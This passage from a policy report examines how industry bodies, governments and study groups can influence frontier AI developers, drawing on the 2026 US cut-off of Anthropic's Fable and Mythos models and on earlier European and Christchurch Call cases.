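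The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published their own plans. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role (Constantin, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026).

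The companies had first sought federal oversight. They decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The most detailed public account of the plans is 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself, which could duplicate the work of the US government's testing centre.

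The model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a government regulator approves its rules. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. Nobody has explained what SAFA could do to a developer that ignored its standards, and without a law requiring membership, a company could presumably leave.

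As a possible remedy, Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, and would lose that protection if a body withdrew its certificate. Several bodies could compete, with safeguards to stop developers from choosing the most lenient. This design is stronger than a single club without government oversight, though it would take away some victims' right to sue.

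SAFA had not launched by early December 2026, as far as public reports show. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave its target launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027.

Meanwhile, six American companies (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed a separate, voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. They promised internal controls on frontier models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. They will also meet regularly to establish common standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests these meetings may matter more than the individual promises if they let the companies cooperate on safety without breaching antitrust law.

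On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor may be able to confirm only that the company met them, a weakness shared by ISO/IEC 42001.

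### Who is likely to write the rules?

The companies have a large advantage in designing the tests that matter most for frontier models. They see a model months before anyone else, own the computers needed to test it and can agree on a method in weeks. If their method is in use by mid-2027, ISO's drafters will probably start from it, because an existing method is easier to adopt than a new one.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" and wrote that the dispute was "over who writes" the rules. Cohere competes with these companies, but his concern is reasonable. 李 reports that SAFA would set the criteria for which models need assessment, and that some people in the industry fear it will shut out developers of open models. SAFA's planners did not expect to include Meta at first. The people they had discussed for senior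 posts were mostly well-known Americans, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

Outside experts still have some opportunities to influence companies. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, so the companies evidently see some value in independent specialists. The companies know less about how their models fail in Amharic or in a rural clinic, and have less commercial reason to find out. If a study group supplied a tested method for finding these failures, companies could add it to their existing tests at little cost.

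Governments also decide whether to accept a private certificate. Suppose SAFA certifies Halden's next model and Halden wants to use the certificate to win contracts with public hospitals in Brazil, India and South Africa. The three governments could refuse the certificate unless SAFA published its test methods, let their experts help write them and tested in local languages. Halden would then have a reason to press SAFA for these changes.

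## How do the companies and their home governments push back?

Companies push back by keeping products out of markets whose rules they dislike and by trying to change rules while officials are still drafting them. Their home governments can do much more. In June 2026, the US government took two of Anthropic's most capable models offline with a single letter, and other governments could only ask for access to be restored.

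### Keeping products off the market

Canada's parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023 to make the largest platforms pay publishers for news. Officials estimated that Meta would owe about C$62 million a year. Rather than pay, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada that August. It continued while wildfires forced thousands of people from their homes, despite appeals from the government, and the block was still in place more than two years later. Google had also threatened to remove news, but agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

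Meta could easily afford to pay. But it said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds, so it lost little by removing news, whereas people expect a search engine to find news. Meta probably also worried that paying in Canada would encourage other governments to pass similar laws.

This worry can make a company leave a market that is worth more than the cost of complying there. Suppose Kenya adopts a testing rule that would cost Halden AI, an invented company, $10 million a year, and that Halden makes $15 million a year there before testing costs. If Halden considers only Kenya, it should comply. But if it expects five other countries to copy the rule at the same cost, and thinks leaving Kenya would deter them, it would give up $15 million a year to save $60 million in testing costs across the six countries.

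A study group could weaken this tactic by getting all six countries to adopt the rule on the same day. If Halden makes $15 million in each country, it would have to give up $90 million to avoid $60 million in costs, and it could no longer deter any of the six from adopting the rule.

Meta has also withheld AI models from the EU. In July 2024 it said the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable for it to release its upcoming Llama models that could interpret images. When the models came out that September, the licence barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using them, though text-only versions remained available. The main issue was privacy law, and the Irish regulator had earlier asked Meta to pause training on Europeans' posts. Yet Meta planned to release the models in the UK, which has almost the same privacy law, so it probably objected more to how regulators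 applied the rules than to the rules themselves. Quick, clear answers from regulators might have removed much of the objection.

Meta gave Llama away, so withholding it cost the company very little revenue. A developer that sells subscriptions would lose more revenue by withdrawing its product. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

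### Lobbying inside the process

Companies can avoid such choices if they influence a text before governments adopt it. In October 2023 Reuters reported that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had sent a confidential draft of its AI ethics guide to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment. The draft was voluntary and listed no unacceptable uses of AI. EU officials had been travelling around Asia to promote stricter rules, but technology executives told Reuters that they preferred ASEAN's approach. The guide that ministers approved early the next year was still voluntary.

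This case is better evidence that the companies had access to the process than that they weakened the guide, because the draft was already voluntary when it reached them and their comments do not appear to be public. OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels is better documented. According to documents that Time magazine obtained in 2023, OpenAI had told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved that June did not classify them as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so it cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone.

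A company can block a proposal more easily in a group that works by consensus than in a legislature. In the BRICS AI Study Group, it needs to persuade only one of eleven governments to object, and it can choose the one that most wants its investment.

Shutting companies out would be a mistake, though. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) points out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Officials who draft a reporting rule without this knowledge could easily ask for records that nobody keeps.

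Companies also propose useful details. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five American developers and found that Anthropic had gone furthest on keeping outside assessors independent. Anthropic suggests, for example, assigning assessors to companies at random so that a developer can't pick a lenient one. Google would have auditors start by checking whether a company followed its own procedures. Meta doesn't mention outside audits and opposes any review before release.

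These disagreements are useful to officials. If Meta tells a study group that a form of testing is impossible, the group can ask Anthropic how it would run the tests. The group should also publish every company's comments next to the changes it made, which ASEAN could have done at almost no cost.

### What does the US government do for its companies?

According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta's plan deals only with cooperation between developers and the US government and leaves out other countries. Meta has good reason to seek the US government's support, since it has defended American technology companies abroad with threats that no company could make.

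In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A voluntary study group doesn't seek such control, but its members may still face American retaliation if they turn its proposals into law. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules burdened American companies. That August he also threatened such countries with limits on chip exports.

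Canada had introduced a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and Canada announced two days later that it would withdraw it. The talks resumed, but about four months later, in October, Trump broke them off again over a television advertisement that the province of Ontario had paid for.

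Other governments resisted. The UK kept its digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. The EU fined Google €2.95 billion that September and X €120 million in December. Later in December, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's online content law, from entering the country.

Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, which helps explain why it gave in so quickly. A study group should expect Washington to pressure whichever member is most exposed, since losing one member can undo a joint threat, as in the earlier example of Halden and South Africa.

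The tariff threat has weakened somewhat. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The government can still use other trade laws, but the one it has normally used against digital taxes requires an investigation first. It also has another way to pressure foreign governments, which it first used on AI in June.

### The June 2026 cut-off

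In early June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations that wanted to find flaws in their own systems. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports about 150 such organisations in more than fifteen countries, including operators of energy, water and health services.

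Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the US government about it, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. This was the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

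The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone, including Americans. Kahn reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

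Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the fault as narrow. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, Fable had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

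The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but this gave the British government no say in whether people in Britain could keep using the model.

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. Emmanuel Macron, the host, argued that broad access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who attended as a guest, shared the concern. European leaders mostly avoided criticising the order and lobbied for trusted status instead, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The summit ended without an agreement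 on the scheme.

At the same meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States to set ground rules for AI. Amodei wanted it to cover structured access to frontier models and a trade in chips that excluded China, according to The Indian Express. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set accepted standards for testing. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. OpenAI's global affairs chief, who attended, said other leaders had accepted the idea too, though OpenAI was not a neutral source. Other governments were discussing how to join an American arrangement a few days after losing access to two leading models.

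American organisations got access back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American companies and agencies to use Mythos, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners the same day. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on 30 June after a national security review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned for all users, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners.

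In return, Anthropic added a filter that, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, blocks Amazon's technique in most cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to give the US government information about misuse and earlier access to models that could affect national security.

In eighteen days, the US government had therefore changed a product worldwide and secured earlier access to future models. These are levels 4 and 5 on the scale of influence. Macron's commercial argument may have helped to end the controls, but the public record links their removal to Anthropic's new safeguards.

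### Who controls access now?

The United States can stop a company from serving foreign customers, even those that have a contract and have broken no rules. This mainly affects models that run on the company's own servers, not open-weight models that a ministry has already downloaded.

Although events moved quickly, the legal basis for the order is uncertain. Export controls usually cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but Anthropic's model stayed on the company's servers and foreigners sent requests to it. Reddie considers it unsettled whether this counts as an export. A company could challenge the next order in court, but its customers would have no service until the court ruled.

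The US government has also intervened in safety testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October the administration dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

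The UK institute is the best example of a foreign government gaining influence through expertise, and it now appears to have regained its access. But that access requires permission from both the company and the US government, which reversed its position twice in about a month. A BRICS testing centre would presumably find it much harder to get US permission.

### What can groups without China ask of Chinese developers?

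Study groups can ask Chinese developers for roughly what they have already promised at home, and can test whatever those developers release openly. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that these closely resembled the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek had not signed. DeepSeek therefore probably objected more to the forum than to the content.

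Beijing also influences who attends. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. DeepSeek's founder had turned down an invitation to the Paris summit the month before. A group that doesn't include China may therefore depend on Beijing even to get a Chinese developer to attend.

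Deeper inspection is even less likely. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, but only after its release, and the weights don't show how the developer trained the model or what the developer withheld.

The two home governments are also building rival groups. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI infrastructure, in December 2025. China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) reports that Washington has warned countries that signed its AI statement that they cannot belong to both, saying "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". India and the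 UAE joined Pax Silica early in 2026 and are also in BRICS with China. If Washington enforces the warning strictly, they will have to be careful about what they sign in either Pax Silica or BRICS.

### Should outside governments stop trying to shape frontier development?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that foreign rules work best when few politicians are paying attention. Mid-level officials can then settle the details, and companies build systems to comply before serious opposition forms. The EU's privacy law spread this way, but AI is now too prominent for that. If an EU rule became a real burden on an AI developer, the developer would ask Washington for help, and Leicht expects the EU to give way.

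Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because American opponents of AI regulation can present safety rules as a foreign import and because countries use up bargaining power they need for their own interests. Leicht wants these countries to defend themselves against AI-enabled crime and terrorism and prepare their economies for disruption. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that they can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

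The June episode supports Leicht's argument about coercion, because a government that fears losing access to a model is in a poor position to threaten its developer. The argument is weaker when companies welcome the influence, as when British testers found faults and developers fixed them. Leicht's argument also predates the EU's power to enforce its rules on frontier models, which began in August. A large fine that survived American pressure would be good evidence against Leicht, but the EU has not yet tried to impose one.

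Governing deployment doesn't remove the dependence either. A country with excellent rules for using Fable in its hospitals could still have lost access to Fable on 12 June.

Schwab and colleagues reply that nobody could properly test Leicht's argument without a record of what these governments had enacted, which their count of provisions was meant to supply. The small number of binding duties on developers arguably helps Leicht's case. But Schwab and colleagues also argue that rules on deployment can't simply replace rules on development. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety training, and the model keeps that ability wherever it is deployed. The prohibitions they found cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so authorities usually can't act until someone causes harm.

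They accept that none of these countries can write a treaty that binds frontier developers on its own. They propose that governments close gaps in their own laws now and build the practical systems, such as incident reporting, that a treaty would need later. This is sensible and fairly cheap, but it doesn't explain how a country like Kenya would get an American company to retrain a model.

In *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, Cyrus Hodes, the founder of AI Safety Connect, worries that rivalry between the United States and China is weakening the AI summits. According to Schwab and colleagues, he sees "convergence through practice" as the most realistic path, in which voluntary promises gradually become shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation.

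Developers converged on publishing safety frameworks, but several then loosened their pledges to pause, so practice can also converge on weaker promises. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge suggests that countries could keep different rules and ask whether another country's mechanism provides equivalent protection.

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, doubt that much will happen before a crisis. The United States has little reason to limit its own industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China won't accept intrusive checks. They point out that nuclear safety norms followed the Chernobyl disaster and that stricter international banking rules followed the 2007–08 financial crisis. Because governments responded best where institutions and experts were already in place, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing draft treaties, emergency contacts and safety institutes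 with crisis powers in advance.

A study group is well suited to this kind of preparation, because drafting and keeping contact lists require no power over companies. But a crisis might strengthen home governments. When US officials thought they had found a dangerous fault in Fable, they shut foreigners out without consulting anyone abroad. A larger scare could easily produce the same reaction. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

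The most ambitious answer, proposed by Abecassis and colleagues at Oxford and other institutions, is for outside governments to build a frontier model together. They argue that a country that buys closed models risks being cut off, that open models lag behind, and that national champions duplicate one another's costs. A partnership could share those costs and recruit widely, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. In late 2025 they projected that a leading training run would cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computing cluster about $20.6 billion.

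Leicht estimates that a four-year programme would cost far more, about $500 billion, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. The figures cover different things, because a competitive developer needs many experiments and repeated investment as well as one successful run. In an interview with the podcast host Tom Reed a week after the June order, Leicht called a joint model the only reliable protection against losing access, but thought it probably wouldn't happen. The partners would need around three million advanced American chips and, at least at first, American coding tools. Washington could refuse to supply both, or retaliate on trade or intelligence sharing.

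Leicht would rather countries trade for access. A country with data-centre sites or a strong position in chip-making could offer them in return for guaranteed use of the best models. Forethought, a research group that is more optimistic about these countries' leverage, wants them to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get. A promise from Anthropic alone would not have preserved access under the June order, so the US government would also have to promise not to cut off access, or at least to give notice.

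## How did Google, Microsoft and other internet companies respond to earlier groups?

Internet companies have sometimes changed their products worldwide because a group with no power over them asked. The best-documented changes followed requests from a committee of regulators, each of whom could enforce the law in their own jurisdiction. When a request carried no threat of enforcement, companies mostly signed documents, attended meetings or published reports. They later withdrew some of their concessions.

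### European privacy regulators and Microsoft Passport

From 1996 to 2018, the data protection authorities of EU member states met in an advisory body called the Article 29 Working Party. It could publish opinions and write letters, but could not fine a company or give it orders. The EU's 1995 privacy directive gave those powers to each national authority. Within its own country, an authority could investigate a company, order it to erase data, ban it from processing data and take it to court.

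In 1999 Microsoft launched Passport, a service that let people log in to many websites with one password. By January 2003 it had more than 250 million accounts, over 40 million of which belonged to EU residents. In July 2002 the Article 29 Working Party published a list of concerns, including security and Microsoft's use of a single permanent identifier for each account. Months of talks followed.

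The Article 29 Working Party's *Working Document on on-line authentication services* (2003) lists what Microsoft promised and by when. By April 2003, people who said they lived in the EU would see a link to a box explaining their rights. Microsoft had up to 18 months to make a larger change, which required recoding the service. It would let users open an account with only a username and password, then choose which personal details to give each website. Until then, anyone who agreed to share a profile sent the same block of details to every participating site they signed in to.

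The box for EU residents was a level 3 change on the five-level scale of influence, and the recoding was level 4. Anyone could use the new controls because Passport did not verify where people lived (Bekker, 2003, *Microsoft Agrees to Beef up Privacy Protections in Passport*).

Microsoft had a legal reason to cooperate. It avoided a possible fine by agreeing to the changes, according to The Register's *EU forces ‘radical’ changes to Passport* (2003). It was also under pressure in the US, where privacy groups had complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law. Microsoft settled with the FTC in August 2002. It agreed to run a security programme with independent audits, and faced penalties of $11,000 per violation per day if it broke the agreement.

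The American settlement doesn't explain everything Microsoft promised in Europe. Directions on Microsoft's *Passport to Address EU Privacy Concerns* (2003) notes that the FTC's conditions were broad, while the European group wanted specific steps by specific dates. Mitchener (2003), in *EU Privacy Authorities Seek Changes in Microsoft 'Passport'*, wrote that the European changes went beyond the American ones, but also that Microsoft had reportedly suggested some of them itself. The final list therefore partly reflected what Microsoft was willing to do.

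Dmytrenko and Nardali, in *Net Passport Under The Scrutiny Of U.S. And EU Privacy Law*, quote a Microsoft product manager who said that the company had been working on improvements for some time before the FTC settlement. They found this account somewhat misleading. The manager was also speaking in September 2002 about an earlier update, so the remark is weak evidence about the recoding that Microsoft promised in January 2003.

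The regulators did not get everything they wanted. Microsoft kept the single identifier and agreed only to explore alternatives, and Hotmail users still had to close their accounts to avoid targeted advertising. The new controls mattered less than expected because eBay and other large websites began to drop Passport in late 2004.

### How long should search engines keep their records?

Search engines log each search and the IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection) it came from. Until 2007 Google kept these logs for as long as it thought useful, according to Out-Law's *Data protection watchdogs’ letter to Google goes public*. That March it announced it would anonymise them after 18 to 24 months.

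In May the Working Party asked Google to justify keeping the data for so long, and in June Google settled on 18 months. Google's privacy counsel, Fleischer (2007), wrote in *How long should Google remember searches?* that the company had considered the Working Party's concerns but firmly rejected any shorter period. He also said that the subject was "just not their field", according to The Register's *Google* (2007). In April 2008 the Working Party published an opinion favouring a six-month limit. Five months later Google cut the period to nine months.

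Google's *Another step to protect user privacy* (2008) gives "to address regulatory concerns" as one reason for the change. Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, said European regulators had pushed Google first to 18 months and then to nine, according to The Register's *Google to ‘anonymize’ user IPs after 9 months* (2008).

The change was at level 4 because Google applied one policy to users everywhere. Novotny (2007) noted in *Google Privacy* that this had a drawback, since a law in one European country requiring search engines to keep logs for longer might lead Google to keep everyone's logs for longer.

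Google had other reasons to improve its reputation for privacy. Two days before the June 2007 cut, the campaign group Privacy International had called it the most hostile internet company on privacy, according to SCL's *Search engines balancing data retention with privacy*. In 2008 a court ordered Google to give the media company Viacom records of what people had watched on YouTube. The US Justice Department was also examining Google's advertising deal with Yahoo, according to eWeek's *Google Reluctantly Halves Search Data Retention to 9 Months*. But Google shortened its retention period twice, each time within months of a request from the Working Party, so the regulators probably deserve much of the credit.

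The Article 29 Working Party never got Google to cut its data retention period to six months. In an October letter, the Working Party (2009) rejected Google's reasons for keeping data for nine months. It also objected that Google anonymised an IP address by deleting only the last part, which left 254 possible addresses.

Microsoft at first said it would shorten its data retention period only if its rivals did too. At a hearing in February, some search companies told the Article 29 Working Party (2009) that competitors with weaker practices could gain an unfair advantage. In January 2010 Microsoft went ahead anyway, announcing it would delete IP addresses from Bing searches after six months instead of 18, for users worldwide.

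Microsoft attributed its decision to delete Bing user data after six months to its work with the Working Party, as well as to business needs and competition, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Will Delete Bing User Data After Six Months* (2010). Bing had about 2% of the European market and Google had 80% (*Microsoft to cut time holds internet search data*, 2010), so Microsoft had less data to lose. It used the announcement to call on Google to do the same.

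In December 2008 Yahoo went further than the other companies by promising to anonymise most of its logs after 90 days. In 2011 it returned to 18 months for search data, saying it needed the data to compete, and nobody could force it to keep the shorter period.

### Why did it matter that members could enforce the law?

When Google ignored the Working Party in 2012, national authorities could take over. Google had merged the privacy policies of most of its services that March, which let it combine a person's data from search, email and YouTube. The Working Party investigated and in October sent Google recommendations, with four months to comply. Twenty-seven authorities signed the letter individually, which they had never done before, according to CNIL, the French authority.

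Google made no significant changes. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK then each began enforcement under their own laws, according to the French authority's statement in *European Data Protection Authorities Order Google to Comply* (Cuniberti, 2013). Spain fined Google €900,000, and France fined it €150,000, the most French law allowed (EDRi, 2014).

Google had revenue of nearly $60 billion in 2013, so it could ignore fines of this size, but repeated investigations and orders in its largest European markets were harder to dismiss. In January 2015 it signed a formal undertaking with the British regulator to make its privacy policy clearer.

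A letter from the Working Party was a fairly good guide to what national regulators would do next. Dealing with the group also saved companies time. Microsoft could negotiate once over Passport instead of separately with fifteen authorities, and the authorities could share the work of analysing a complicated service.

Even so, the regulators were unsure how far their authority extended. Search companies disputed whether European law applied to businesses based elsewhere. After three years of talks, the Working Party sought help from the companies' home government. In May 2010 it asked the FTC to examine whether Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were breaking American law, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Calls on FTC to Investigate Online Retention*.

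A letter from the BRICS AI Study Group would not carry the same warning unless members sent their privacy regulators and agreed in advance which of them would act if a company refused.

### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of promises to remove terrorist and violent extremist online material. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies supported it at the start, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist & violent extremist content online* (2019). The companies included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. The US government did not join until 2021, so the American companies signed without their home government,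 as some did with the Paris Call on AI in 2026.

The Call contains 25 voluntary commitments, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*. Companies promised, among other things, to prevent uploads of terrorist material, reduce the risks of livestreaming, report on what they removed and review whether their recommendation systems led people towards such material. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises. Governments had consulted the large American platforms on the text, but campaigners at a meeting before the launch received it only two working days in advance, according to Access Now, a digital rights group.

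Facebook announced on the eve of the launch that it would suspend people from livestreaming after one serious violation of its rules. The most lasting change was to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Its members share a database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist material. When one company adds the hash of a video, the others can find copies on their own platforms and deal with them under their own rules, as GIFCT (2026) explains.

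In September 2019 the companies announced that GIFCT would become an independent organisation. In *Christchurch Call*, New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) describes the Call as "the driving impetus" for this reform. The ministry has an interest in the Call's success, but the companies, in a statement quoted in Scoop's *Christchurch Call*, also presented the new body as a way to carry out their promises under the Call. EFF, another digital rights group, objected that companies would still lead the board and provide most of the money. It added that outsiders could not tell how often the database wrongly flagged material.

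A rough comparison of two attacks suggests that large platforms became faster at stopping livestreams of violence but could not control smaller sites. Facebook removed the Christchurch stream only after it had ended and police had alerted the company. When a gunman streamed an attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the Amazon-owned platform Twitch cut the stream within two minutes of the first shots, but people viewed a copy on another site more than three million times before it came down.

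Better evidence is scarce. A New Zealand cabinet paper, DPMC's *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023), describes substantial efforts by companies to improve their recommendation systems but says the effects are hard to understand without independent study; researchers lacked access to the data. GIFCT commissioned an outside assessment, BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*, but it covered GIFCT itself, not its member companies' actions.

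The Christchurch Call's advisory network of campaigners and academics tried to assess whether signatories had kept their promises. Senior staff in governments and companies objected to the finished reports, and most of the network voted not to publish them, according to *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN)* (2023) by the Internet Governance Project at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The project left the network in protest. The network did publish the 20-page *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023) that month, which drew on a selected sample of signatories.

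Howell (2024), in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, doubts that the Call had much effect. For example, the Call promoted a tool that Google built for smaller platforms, but Howell thinks Google would very likely have built it anyway. This view is reasonable for individual tools but less convincing for the GIFCT reform, which the companies linked to the Call.

Laws may also have influenced the companies. Three weeks after the attack, Australia made it a crime for platforms to leave recordings of extreme violence online, with fines of up to 10% of annual turnover. The EU had already proposed a law requiring platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an order. New Zealand and France had no joint power to punish anyone, but the companies knew that governments were ready to legislate.

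Interest later faded. Google and Meta missed a leaders' meeting in November 2023, which annoyed the French president, although OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call then, according to Witton (2023). In July 2024 the Call became a non-governmental organisation. According to CADE's *New Zealand transforms Christchurch Call into tech-supported NGO*, it now relies on contributions from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, which will make it harder for it to criticise them.

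### The EU hate-speech code

In May 2016 the European Commission agreed a code of conduct with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The companies promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts where necessary. The Commission could not fine a company that failed to do so.

However, it did arrange regular tests, each lasting about six weeks. Campaign groups and some public bodies across the EU reported posts they considered illegal and recorded what happened. They sent some reports through tools available to any user and others through channels reserved for trusted organisations.

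| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

A higher removal rate is not necessarily better, because no court had ruled on the posts and companies may have been right to leave some of them up. The first test also covered only 600 reports in nine countries, compared with about 3,600 in 21 countries in the last test. But the share of reports reviewed within a day more than doubled in just over a year, which is too large a change for the difference in samples to explain.

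Both the threat of legislation and a new German law reinforced the code. After the poor results of December 2016, Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible, warned that the companies would have to improve quickly to show that legislation was unnecessary. In 2017, Germany passed a law that gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts after a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. Companies that hired moderators to comply with the German law could also use them to meet the code's target.

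Most of the improvement counts as level 3, because the tests measured only how companies handled reports from Europe. Some effects reached beyond Europe, because companies first checked a post against their own worldwide rules and removed it everywhere if it broke them.

The results worsened after 2020, partly because new members such as TikTok changed which companies the averages covered. But Facebook's removal rate also fell, from about 88% in the 2020 test to 70% in the 2021 test. The last test ended in May 2022, five months before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so his purchase can't explain the decline. The companies may have paid less attention to the code once they expected a binding EU law to replace the threat of legislation behind it.

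### The EU disinformation code

The disinformation code began with an expert group, somewhat like a study group, that the Commission had set up. In March 2018 the group recommended a voluntary code, and Facebook, Google and Twitter signed one that October. Microsoft joined in 2019. The companies promised to cut off advertising income to sites that spread disinformation, label political adverts, act against fake accounts and help researchers.

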